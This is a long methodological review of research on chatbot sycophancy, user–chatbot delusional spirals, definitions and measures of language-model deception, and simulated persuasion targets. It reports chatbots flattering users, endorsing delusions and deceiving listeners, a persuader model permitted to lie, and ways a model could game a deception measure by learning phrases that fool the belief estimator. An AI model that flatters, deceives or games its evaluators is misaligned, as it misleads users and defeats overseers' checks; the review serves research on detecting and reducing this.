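The test adapts a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The rule here was that all three numbers must be even, but most people think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, following different instructions for each of five groups.

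| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To obey the rule but break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction on sequences, only to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To obey both the rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No special instruction | 5.9% |

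The fivefold gap between the random and default chatbots is the most striking result, but it comes from an exploratory comparison. Batista and Griffiths's central preregistered prediction about discovery did not clearly hold. Participants with the confirming chatbot found the rule less often than those with the disconfirming one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .143). Participants with the default chatbot also found it less often than those with the disconfirming one, and that difference was narrowly significant (p = .043, one-sided).

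The paper also describes the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but for discovery, differences of up to 11.9 percentage points qualified as equivalent. A confirming chatbot with a discovery rate of 17% could therefore have counted as equivalent to the default one, even though its rate would have been higher than the disconfirming chatbot's.

The predictions about confidence were much more accurate. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random sequences. Among people who never found the rule, confidence also rose with the confirming chatbot, by 10.5 points, and fell with the disconfirming one, by 15.8. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group,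 but dropout alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

The random group's results fit poorly with a theory of ideal reasoners. Someone who had "all even" among their candidate rules should have become more confident in it with every irregular even sequence. Instead, most participants found that their guess was wrong and had no good replacement.

Other accounts predict much the same pattern. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that people tend to test cases they expect to fit their hypothesis. This positive test strategy is often sensible, but it misleads when the hypothesis is a special case of the true rule, because every such test then succeeds. Participants in Wason's original task ran these tests themselves, whereas here the chatbot ran them. The experiment therefore shows that a user can be misled without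 looking for confirmation, but not that she updates by Bayes' rule. Someone who simply gains confidence when a sequence fits and loses it when one doesn't would produce the same ordering of the groups.

The size of the confidence change doesn't settle the matter either, because the Bayesian prediction depends on how participants think the chatbot chooses its sequences. With whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 48 runs of three consecutive even numbers and 125,000 ordered sequences of three even numbers. If participants think the chatbot draws at random from the sequences that fit the rule, seeing 8-10-12 should multiply their odds on "consecutive even numbers" over "any even numbers" by about 2,600. If they think it picks 8-10-12 only to check their guess, the odds shouldn't change, because the sequence fits both rules. A rise of 9.5 points is compatible with many assumptions between these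 two.

### Mutual influence in real conversations

A delusion develops over weeks, much longer than a game that takes about five minutes. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

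Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message, the log-odds are

α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α is the user's baseline, z₁ is what remains of the influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the same for the user's own. Each new delusional message adds 1 to the relevant z, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion at every turn. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Each of the four pathways therefore has a strength β and a half-life, the number of turns in which half of the influence disappears.

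| Pathway | β | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds at the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 |

The last column is calculated from the fitted values. It is easier to compare than β because influence decays once before it first acts. For an average participant with no earlier influence remaining, a delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional from 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from 5% to 8%.

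Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong, brief influence on chatbots and that chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. They are right about the timing, but summed over all later turns, one message from the user has a larger effect on the chatbot (1.6 units of log-odds) than one from the chatbot has on the user (0.9). Averaged over the logs, the chatbots' effect on users is larger (0.38, compared with 0.24 for users' effect on chatbots), mainly because the chatbots endorsed delusions much more often than the users did.

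To test for mutual influence, Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. The two-way model fits significantly better (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, p < .001). But with about 181,000 user messages, even a slight improvement is highly significant. The pathway raises the probability the model assigns to the correct label by about 0.8% per user message, so it does little to help predict any single message.

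Better prediction also doesn't establish a cause. A user who has stopped sleeping may write stranger messages, draw stranger replies, and get worse for reasons unrelated to the replies. The labelling could also produce some of the link. The language model was given the three preceding messages along with the one it was labelling, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have affected how it labelled the user's next message. In a validation sample, human raters agreed with about two-thirds of the model's flags on user messages.

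The choice of logs limits the findings further. *The Dynamics of Delusion* drew on members of the Human Line Project's support group and on people referred through media contacts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, from the same research group, describes collecting conversations from volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them and excluding logs that showed no sign of delusion. The sample therefore leaves out people who mentioned a strange idea, had the chatbot agree, and soon forgot about it. Including them might well lower the estimated influence of chatbots on users, and without them the logs can't show how often agreement leads to delusion.

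Even so, the simulated spirals seem to leave out the largest average influence in the logs, which is the chatbot's influence on itself, at 1.09. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot has no such persistence, and if the simulated user expresses doubt, it supports that doubt. A real chatbot that has spent fifty messages on a user's cosmic mission may continue with it even when she starts to doubt it.

The labels record what people write, and someone who is convinced that he lives in a false universe may still ask about spreadsheets. The short half-lives could therefore occur even if users were Bayesian and never forgot a piece of evidence.

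### Advice that brought people closer together

Neither study compares people who used a chatbot with people who did not. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) makes this comparison with 1,510 American adults and 30 decision tasks, such as splitting $3 with a stranger, dividing money between savings and shares, or estimating a tax bill. Each participant did ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. One chatbot had a prompt designed to imitate ordinary consumer products, and the other also had an instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

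The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Even so, the gap between participants who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chatbot. One might expect the gap to grow if people took the chatbot's considerations at face value, and 82.3% of the 249 researchers who forecast the result predicted that it would. The gap did not change significantly with the more sycophantic chatbot, which favoured the participant's leaning in 77% of the considerations it raised.

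Part of the narrowing between the groups may be an artefact of three tasks that had only two options, where almost any wavering brings the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty about their choices in those tasks, rather than the choices themselves, the estimate fell to 0.134 but remained clearly different from zero. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer.

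To explain the result, they propose a model in which users expect flattery and subtract it. Two users start with opposite leanings, and their best guesses are a distance D apart. The chatbot has useful information but shifts its message by an amount b towards whichever side the user favours. She expects a shift of b̂, takes that off, and gives what is left a weight w between 0 and 1. The distance between the two users then changes by

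w × [2(b − b̂) − D]

If users expect exactly as much flattery as they get, b equals b̂ and the distance shrinks by wD, however sycophantic the chatbot is. More flattery than they expect pushes them apart again, so naive users, who expect too little, converge less than sophisticated users, who expect the right amount.

The results fit this model, but they also fit one in which users are naive. Without a chatbot, D is 1.03 standard deviations. Sophisticated users who give the advice a weight of 0.21 would reproduce the narrowing seen with the ordinary chatbot, and 0.44 standard deviations of unexpected flattery would account for the result with the more sycophantic one. Users who expect no flattery and give the advice a weight of 0.38 would produce the same two results if the ordinary chatbot shifted its message by 0.23 standard deviations and the more sycophantic one by 0.47. Such a doubling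 is plausible, since the measured bias in the considerations also doubled, from 29 to 59 percentage points. Even wholly naive users can converge, because a slanted message still contains information that is the same for both sides.

Conlon and Schwardmann find that people who use AI at least weekly converged more than others (p = 0.02), which they take as some support for sophistication. Frequent users may have learned to discount flattery. But they also rated the conversations as considerably more useful, so they may have converged more because they gave the advice more weight.

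### Whether people discount flattery

More direct evidence favours the naive-user model. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. People saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. This perception is close to the false assumption that makes the naive simulated user vulnerable. The sycophantic chatbots also made attitudes more extreme through a one-sided choice of facts, while their validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

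Warning people about the flattery has so far done little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Banners warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The banners had little effect on how convinced participants were that they had been in the right, or on how willing they were to make amends.

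A sophisticated user should have discounted the chatbot's support once she knew about it, but the warnings barely changed what people thought of the chatbot, and even an ideal reasoner would adjust little after such a small change. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. For participants' belief that they were right, the data are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found a similar gap with plain accuracy figures. Participants who learned how accurate an AI's recommendations were had more realistic beliefs about its accuracy afterwards, but they had moved towards the recommendations about as much as other participants.

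People can learn to discount a chatbot if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. With feedback after each question, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. This doesn't mean that participants reasoned badly, because the questions had two options and people in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right. Participants could therefore infer almost nothing about who was mistaken when they disagreed with the chatbot. Many of the questions that people bring to chatbots are similarly hard to check. A user who asks whether she treated her sister unfairly, for example, may never get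 the feedback she would need to learn how much to discount the answer.

### What the model of the user can predict

The experiments best support the Bayesian account's predictions about the direction of an effect. When a chatbot's evidence was made more selective, people moved towards their starting view or moved away from it less. This happened in a number game, in political discussions and in economic decisions. An evaluator could reasonably use a model of a naive Bayesian user to rank two chatbots by how strongly they entrench what people already think.

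Both the size of the effect and its overall sign, compared with no chatbot, depend on how much weight users give the advice, how much flattery they expect and how they think the chatbot selects its examples. None of these studies measured all three separately. An evaluator who assumed that every sycophantic chatbot drives people apart would have made the same wrong forecast as most of the researchers.

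The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found doesn't refute the simulated spirals. Their participants received four or five replies per conversation, too few for even the naive simulated user to spiral. Spirals are also rare when flattery is mild, so a few people could become dangerously certain while the average participant moved towards a sensible answer.

To detect that, researchers would need to track individuals' beliefs. Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the default chatbot in the number game, but the standard deviation was 22.7, so many participants' confidence may have fallen. The decision experiment recorded only one leaning and one choice per task, and the chat logs contain messages rather than beliefs. Studies would need to ask people what they believe after every turn to test whether any one person's confidence changes as Bayes' rule predicts.

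## Measuring deception by what a modelled listener comes to believe

Most of the experiments so far measured how much a conversation changed people's beliefs or confidence. The size of that change doesn't show whether people were informed or deceived. A buyer may change her mind about a house as much when a survey finds dry rot as when a rival bidder tricks her into believing it is there.

Akbulut and colleagues call persuasion rational when the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether it does. With an explicit model of the listener, an evaluator can calculate what the modelled listener believes or chooses after the conversation and compare that with what the same listener would have believed or chosen if told the truth, or if told nothing.

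### Deception as regret

Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, describe a seller who talks to a buyer about a house, after which the buyer decides whether to visit it. The buyer has beliefs about the house, goals, and a picture of how the seller chooses what to say, which may be wrong. She uses that picture to update her beliefs after each message, and then takes the action that looks best to her. The degree of deception is her regret at having listened:

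regret = E[reward | she acts on her prior beliefs] − E[reward | she acts on her beliefs after listening]

Both rewards are calculated for the house as it really is. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The paper's equation subtracts in the other order, but its text clearly treats positive regret as deception.) The reward can be what the buyer gains from her decision, the accuracy of her beliefs, or a mixture of the two.

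The baseline here is never having heard the speaker. It avoids requiring the whole truth, which would be impractical because no seller can describe everything about a house. But it also means that a seller who notices that the buyer wrongly believes the roof is new, and says nothing, causes no regret. The economist Joel Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, instead calls a message deceptive if another message would have produced more accurate beliefs. This definition covers the seller's silence about the roof, but taken literally it also covers almost anything short of full disclosure. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses a standard between these two. It counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact mattered, and the reply would leave the user with a false understanding.

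### A true statement that deceives and a false one that helps

The truthful but selective chatbot in the simulated spirals misled users with facts alone. A single true remark can also mislead a listener, and a lie can help the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sketch both cases in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, and invented numbers can illustrate them.

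Suppose a buyer needs four bedrooms. A visit is worth 6 units to her if the house has them and −4 if it doesn't, so she should go if she thinks the chance that it has them is above 40%. She starts at 30%, and she assumes that the seller's statements are true 90% of the time.

The house has two bedrooms and three bathrooms, and the seller mentions only the bathrooms. The buyer expects three bathrooms in 80% of four-bedroom houses and 20% of others. Allowing for the seller's possible errors, she puts the probability of hearing this remark at 0.74 if the house has four bedrooms and 0.26 if it does not. Her belief that it has four bedrooms rises to 55%, so she visits and loses 4 units. Her regret is 4, even though the seller's remark was true.

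A second house is small but has four bedrooms, and the seller falsely says it is big. Before the lie, the buyer thought there was a 25% chance that it was big. In her experience, 60% of big houses and 20% of small ones have four bedrooms, so she put the chance of four bedrooms at 30%. After the lie, she thinks there is a 75% chance that the house is big and a 50% chance that it has four bedrooms. She visits and gains 6 units, so her regret is −6 and the seller counts as altruistic.

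If the reward is accuracy and the two errors are weighted equally, the verdict on this lie changes to deceptive. Her error about the bedrooms falls by 20 percentage points, but her error about the size rises by 50. The 2024 paper leaves open how to judge a case like this.

Its user study suggests that people judging deception care more about beliefs than outcomes. Fifty participants rated how deceptive the speaker was in ten interactions from each of three situations. In the housing situation, their ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with regret measured in beliefs, 0.34 with regret measured in outcomes, and 0.70 with a combination of the two. The three measures ranked in the same order for a nutritionist's advice and for small talk between colleagues, but all the correlations were lower. The combination reached 0.37 for the advice and 0.48 for the small talk. It has an advantage over either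 measure alone because its weights were fitted to human ratings by regression.

### Estimating the listener's beliefs

The 2025 study applied the belief version to conversations between language models. One model played a seller, a nutritionist, a charity worker or a negotiator, and another played an unsuspecting listener. In most of the tasks the speaker knew five facts that could each be true or false. The study's measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the listener's total error per message from the speaker:

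misalignment = (1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

Here φ lists the facts as 1 or 0, b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before the first message and after the last, n is the number of messages, and the bars add up the differences across facts. In one published example, an honest seller greatly changes a buyer's beliefs and leaves all five correct. Measuring the size of the shift gives this seller a high deception score, while misalignment is strongly negative, as it should be for an honest seller.

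The measure's formal definition treats the listener as a simple Bayesian who thinks each statement is very probably true. To calculate the measure, however, Abdulhai and colleagues asked a language model to read the conversation and guess what the listener believed about each fact. The results therefore depend on a language model that nobody can inspect in the way they can inspect the definition.

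To compare it with rival measures, 20 people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's error | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the belief changes, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Deception count | Share of messages that a language model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that a language model calls false | 0.61 |
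| Deception rating | A language model's rating from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

Belief misalignment has the highest correlation, but with 60 conversations the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. The second-ranked measure, which is not the regret of the 2024 definition despite its name, ignores whether beliefs got better or worse. It did nearly as well, which suggests the sample contained few honest conversations with large belief shifts, the cases belief misalignment was designed to get right. The raters also judged the speaker without taking part in the conversation, and nobody compared the estimated beliefs with those of a person who had taken part.

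The study's examples give reason to doubt the belief estimates. In one, a charity worker talks about a planned kitchen in Kenya and avoids the charity's weak points. The conversation scores 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to omission, saying that the donor comes to believe the charity has already helped 100 children. But according to the estimates they list, the donor believed this before the charity worker's first message. The whole score comes from two changes in the final estimate, where the donor starts to believe that the charity has high overheads and stops believing in the kitchen, although the two had discussed it throughout. In another example, the estimate of a patient's beliefs after the nutritionist's first reply is identical to the list of what the patient would prefer to do, so the language model may have listed wishes instead of beliefs.

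### The reported rates

The study's best-known figure is that language models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns without being told to. This figure matches the average deception count, for which a language model judges whether each message is deceptive, and doesn't come from the belief measure.

Belief misalignment averaged 0.41, but the score was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so this isn't a rate of 41%. Raw scores in the housing task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling maps that range onto 0 to 1, a conversation that leaves the listener's accuracy unchanged scores 0.67, and the housing average of 0.42 means that listeners ended up better informed on average. The abstract reports a 43% rate of deception for models trained on human feedback, but in the published misalignment scores the six instruction-tuned models average 0.41 and the two models without instruction tuning average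 0.43. All eight models are far behind those of late 2026.

A measure of deception should rise when the speaker is told to lie. Across eight models and four tasks, the study's measure fell in 12 of the 32 comparisons. In the housing task, five of the eight models scored as more deceptive when told to be honest than when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may override the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may add so many caveats that they confuse the listener. Both explanations are possible, but errors in the estimated beliefs could produce the same pattern, and the study doesn't rule that out.

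### Training against the measure

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the housing task with a penalty for belief misalignment. The best version scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. They report this as a 77.6% reduction in deception, but the percentage means little because zero on this scale doesn't mean "no deception". The reward for the sales task fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Fine-tuning a model on filtered conversations instead reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the task reward at 0.52, which may be the better trade-off.

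The study used the same measure as the training penalty and as the test. A model could lower its score by informing the listener, or by learning which phrases make the belief estimator record a correct belief. The study did not run a trial in which people talk to the trained seller and then state what they believe about the house, which would distinguish the two.

There is still good reason to penalise false beliefs rather than false sentences, because a ban on false sentences would permit the remark about the bathrooms. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) analyses both penalties in a model where a sender wants the receiver to think highly of something, such as a company's prospects. A higher penalty for departing from literal truth reduces exaggeration but makes messages less informative, because language describes the facts imperfectly. A higher penalty for inducing wrong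 beliefs makes messages both more informative and more exaggerated, but the exaggeration is harmless in the model because the receiver knows how much to subtract.

Training with an inaccurate model of the listener would lose that protection. If the modelled listener takes 20% off every figure, an AI system can leave her with the correct belief only by overstating figures by 25%. Training would reward that overstatement, and a real user who took the figures at face value would believe numbers that were 25% too high.

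### Flattery in the AI's own judgments

A Bayesian benchmark can also help assess how a chatbot responds to a user's opinions. If the chatbot agrees with her, it may be flattering her, or it may be reasonably treating her opinion as evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two in *BASIL* by studying how the AI system revises its own stated probabilities. They don't model the user's beliefs, so their results don't show whether anybody was deceived.

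They asked language models for the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in agreement, under three conditions. The prompt contained no opinion, a named third person's belief that the outcome would happen, or the user's belief that it would. The difference between the last two is their estimate of sycophancy. With GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.40, enough to move a probability from 50% to 60%. But a third person's opinion raised them by 0.32, which leaves less than 0.08 for sycophancy. If they had compared only the first and last conditions, they would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. With the smallest Llama model, a third person's opinion had almost no effect, while the user's opinion raised the log-odds by 1.16.

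This comparison assumes that the user's opinion deserves the same weight as a stranger's. But a user who asks about her own negotiation may well know more about it than a stranger, and a chatbot that gave her opinion extra weight for that reason would appear to be flattering her.

The second test in *BASIL* uses Bayes' rule directly. The researchers calculate what a model's probability should be after the evidence, given its stated prior and likelihoods, and measure how far its actual answers are from this. The user's opinion usually made the error larger when the model had changed its probability too much, but moved it closer to the right answer when it had changed too little, so flattery could look like better reasoning. The calculation doesn't include the opinion as evidence, though, so even a reasonable response to the opinion may count as an error.

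Atwell and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on its most coherent answers. The extra effect of the user's opinion over a third person's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, largely because the effect of the third person's opinion rose from roughly zero to 0.66.

### Changing the listener

*BASIL* has to assume how much weight an opinion deserves, and a listener-based definition of deception needs more assumptions of this kind. Whether a statement counts as deceptive depends on the listener's assumed goals, prior beliefs and trust in the speaker, and changing any one of them can reverse the result.

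Whether a false claim helps or harms a listener can depend on her goals. The false claim that the small house was big helped a buyer who needed four bedrooms. If a buyer who wants a big house hears the same claim, and her gain and loss from a visit are the same, her belief that the house is big rises from 25% to 75%, so she visits and loses 4 units.

The effect of a false claim depends on what the listener already believed. Suppose 65% of donations to a charity reach children, its fundraiser claims 70%, and donors move halfway towards any figure they hear. A donor who had assumed 80% ends at 75%, so the false figure cuts her error from 15 points to 10. A donor who knew the true figure ends at 67.5%, so the fundraiser has deceived her.

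Suppose the buyer who heard about the three bathrooms is less trusting and thinks that sellers lead with their best feature. She expects only 10% of sellers with four bedrooms to talk about bathrooms instead, compared with 50% of other sellers. The same remark that deceived the trusting buyer then lowers the probability she gives to four bedrooms from 30% to 20%, which is closer to the truth.

Some evaluators try to avoid the problem by leaving the listener out. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, compares what a system conveys with a set of reference facts. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents, looks for systematic attempts to cause a false belief, including misdirection that uses only true statements. These approaches suit plain falsehoods, which are false whoever hears them. But to decide that a true statement is misleading, a judge has to imagine someone it would mislead,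 and so still relies on unstated assumptions about the listener.

The best reply to the objection is that the verdict should depend on the listener, because the same remark can mislead one person and inform another. An evaluator can therefore specify the listeners and report how the verdict varies among them. The US Federal Trade Commission, as Sobel notes, already uses a standard listener when it judges advertising from the standpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably.

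Sobel also shows when goals can be ignored. Let μ be the listener's beliefs after one message and μ′ her beliefs after another. He calls μ′ more strongly deceptive than μ if, for some p of at least 0 and below 1,

μ = pμ′ + (1 − p) × (certainty of the truth)

In other words, she would get μ by taking μ′ and shifting some probability from every possibility to the true one. He proves that this condition holds exactly when μ′ never leads to a better decision than μ, whatever the listener wants, and leads to a worse one for some goals. The bathroom remark satisfies the condition for the trusting buyer, if μ stands for her beliefs without the remark and the only question is whether there are four bedrooms. The lie about the size of the second house does not, which is why it could help one buyer and harm another. Many misleading messages will fail the condition.

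It also takes the beliefs as given, so an evaluator still has to estimate the listener's prior and trust separately. For trust, the model at least shows what to measure. The bathroom remark pushes a buyer towards the false conclusion unless she thinks sellers with four bedrooms are only about a third as likely as other sellers to talk about bathrooms first. An evaluator can ask real buyers how likely they think each kind of seller is to do so.

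## A belief network in place of the person being persuaded

The belief-based measure of deception relied on a language model's guesses about what a listener believed. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) instead had people talk to a persuasive chatbot and report their own belief after every message. They then built an explicit cognitive model of the person being persuaded, whom they call the target, and compared it with language models playing the target. They call the whole framework PersuasionTrace.

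### What people reported during the conversation

The data cover 255 conversations, each with a different participant in the US. Each participant first rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. Its instructions allowed it to lie and limited each message to about 300 characters. In the standard version, it sent four messages, and the participant gave a new rating after each one.

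Thirty-two people had this standard conversation about a set claim. Another 106 discussed a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and 24 talked to the chatbot by voice. In all three groups, beliefs moved towards the chatbot's side significantly more than in a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, although the control group had only nine people.

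The evidence on how belief moves within a conversation comes from the remaining 84 people, who all discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid". Moore and colleagues sorted their ratings into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely moved, shifting by an average of 0.039 towards the chatbot's side on a scale from 0 to 1. The 40 in the other group shifted by an average of 0.437. They moved a long way early in the conversation and then drifted partly back, which a single rating at the end would not have shown.

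These groups may not be two distinct types of person, because the sorting method, k-means, produces as many groups as the researcher asks for. It would have returned two even if people's susceptibility varied smoothly. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the groups mostly reflect how much people moved overall. Some of the drift may also be chance, because people who happened to overstate an early change were more likely to end up in the group that moved, and their later ratings would tend to be less extreme.

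People who began with a stronger belief in the claim were more likely to be in the group that moved (p = 0.0027). This may be because their ratings had further to fall, since a chatbot arguing against the claim can lower a rating of 95 by up to 95 points but a rating of 55 by only up to 55. Emotional messages were also more common in that group (p = 0.043), but the chatbot adapted its messages to the conversation, so this doesn't show that emotion caused the shift.

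### From a message to a change in belief

The simulated target is a Bayesian network, a set of statements joined by arrows. Each statement has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it. The network for the social media claim includes the beliefs that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens attention spans and that digital literacy programmes reduce the harm. If the target's belief that feeds shorten attention spans grows stronger, the probability of the claim also rises.

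To build the network for each claim, one language model proposed four related beliefs and the arrows between them. A second model scored how likely a randomly selected American adult was to hold each combination of beliefs, and the researchers calculated the tables from those scores. After removing unusable links, they had networks for 27 claims, averaging 3.45 related beliefs each. They used no human data to build the networks, even though the 84 people in the social media conversations had rated the related beliefs before and after talking to the chatbot.

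Each message from the persuader then passes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five arguments. For each one, it records which beliefs the argument concerns, how relevant it is to them, how far it supports the persuader's goal, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. A set of formulas turns each argument into a likelihood ratio and updates the network.
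3. A language model receives the updated beliefs and writes the target's reply.

For an argument about one belief, the formulas in the second step are

f = (φ / 3) × r

u = 2(p − 0.5)

LR = 1 + fu if u is positive, and 1 / (1 + f|u|) if u is negative

Here r is the argument's relevance to the belief, from 0 to 1. The support score p runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. The force φ depends on how well the style of the argument suits the target. Each simulated target has one of three temperaments and so responds only to logic, only to emotion or only to authority. If u is zero, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief does not change.

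Suppose the network has a single related belief, that feeds shorten attention spans, and the target gives it a 50% chance. She gives the claim a 66% chance if this belief is true and 34% if it is false, so her overall probability for the claim is 50%. She responds only to logic. The persuader wants to raise her agreement and describes a study of falling attention spans, which the language model scores at 0.9 for logic, 0.9 for support and 1 for relevance. If φ is the sum, over the three styles, of the argument's score times her susceptibility, which would explain the division by 3, then φ = 0.9 and

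f = 0.9/3 × 1 = 0.3

u = 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8

LR = 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24

Her odds on the related belief rise from 1 to 1.24, which takes its probability from 50% to 55.4%. The probability of the claim becomes 0.554 × 0.66 + 0.446 × 0.34, or 51.7%.

The result depends on how the language model labels the argument. If the model had treated the study as evidence about the claim itself, with the same scores, the target's belief in the claim would have risen to 55.4%, an increase about three times as large. In this network, studies of attention spans can't raise that belief above 66%, however many the persuader cites.

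### What the update rule leaves out

The formulas do not easily reproduce the human pattern, in which beliefs shift early and then partly return. When the language model scores an argument as helping the persuader, the formulas move the target's beliefs in the persuader's direction, and they have no term for later reconsideration. The target can drift back only if the language model scores some of the persuader's arguments as working against the persuader's goal.

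The timing of the simulated target's belief changes is also a problem. Suppose she starts out 90% sure of a claim, and each of four opposing messages divides her odds by 1.5. Her belief falls to 86%, 80%, 73% and then 64%, so the drops grow from about 4 points to 9. People whose beliefs shifted did so mostly at the start. The simulated target could also shift early if the persuader used its strongest arguments first, but messages of equal strength shift a firm belief by more each time. Of the 84 people in the social media conversations, 54 began with a belief of at least 65%.

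People's response to claims of authority may also differ from the model's. In the 32 standard conversations, messages that built up the speaker's own credibility were associated with smaller shifts (p = 0.048), and 750 debates from an earlier study showed the same pattern (p = 0.031). This doesn't prove that such claims backfire, since persuaders may have resorted to them when a conversation was already going badly. In the simulation, however, one of the three temperaments responds only to authority, and claims of authority can't backfire by annoying the target, because a style she dislikes only reduces an argument's force to zero.

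The calculation includes emotion only as a weight on an argument. Moore and colleagues write that they did not try to model trust built over a relationship or the feeling that an argument threatens one's identity. Those omissions matter more when evaluating a companion chatbot than when evaluating four short messages from a stranger about school uniforms.

The formulas also don't discount an argument the target has already heard. If a persuader describes the same study in all four messages and the language model scores it the same way each time, the study counts as four pieces of evidence. A persuader could learn to exploit this flaw in training.

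Because the formulas are explicit, researchers could add a rule that reduces the effect of repeated arguments. The language model that scores the arguments is much harder to examine, and it supplies most of the numbers in the calculation.

### Comparisons with language models

Moore and colleagues compared the network target with two others, both of which received the target's starting belief. The first was a plain language model with a short instruction to reply as the participant and report its current agreement. The second was a language model that also received the network's related beliefs but did not use the update formulas.

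| Test | Network target | Plain language model | Language model given the beliefs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, from 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in replaying human conversations | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
| Difference between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | Not measured |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | Not measured |

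In the first test, GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations from each source, along with the belief ratings after each message, and scored how human the target seemed. The network target's score did not differ significantly from the human score, and both language models scored significantly lower.

The judge's scores depend on both the belief ratings and how the target writes, and the network target had an advantage in writing. Its language model had detailed instructions to keep replies short, push back on styles of argument it disliked and ask questions, while the plain language model had almost no guidance on style. This difference in instructions could account for much of the 17-point gap. Scoring the belief ratings without the text, or giving all three targets the same writing instructions, would have separated the effect of the belief network from the effect of the writing.

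A score above the human one also shows that the judge was measuring conversations against its own idea of human behaviour, since nothing can be more humanlike than real people. It is also unclear which human conversations the judge scored. According to the paper, all 50 came from the standard group, but that group had only 32, so the judge must have scored some more than once or received others from elsewhere.

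The replay test gives better evidence because it uses real outcomes. Moore and colleagues started each simulated target with the beliefs of one of the 84 people in the social media conversations and ran a new conversation. They then compared the result with what happened to people who had started with similar beliefs. The error is the average of how far off the simulation was on the final belief in the claim, the final related beliefs, and the changes in those related beliefs.

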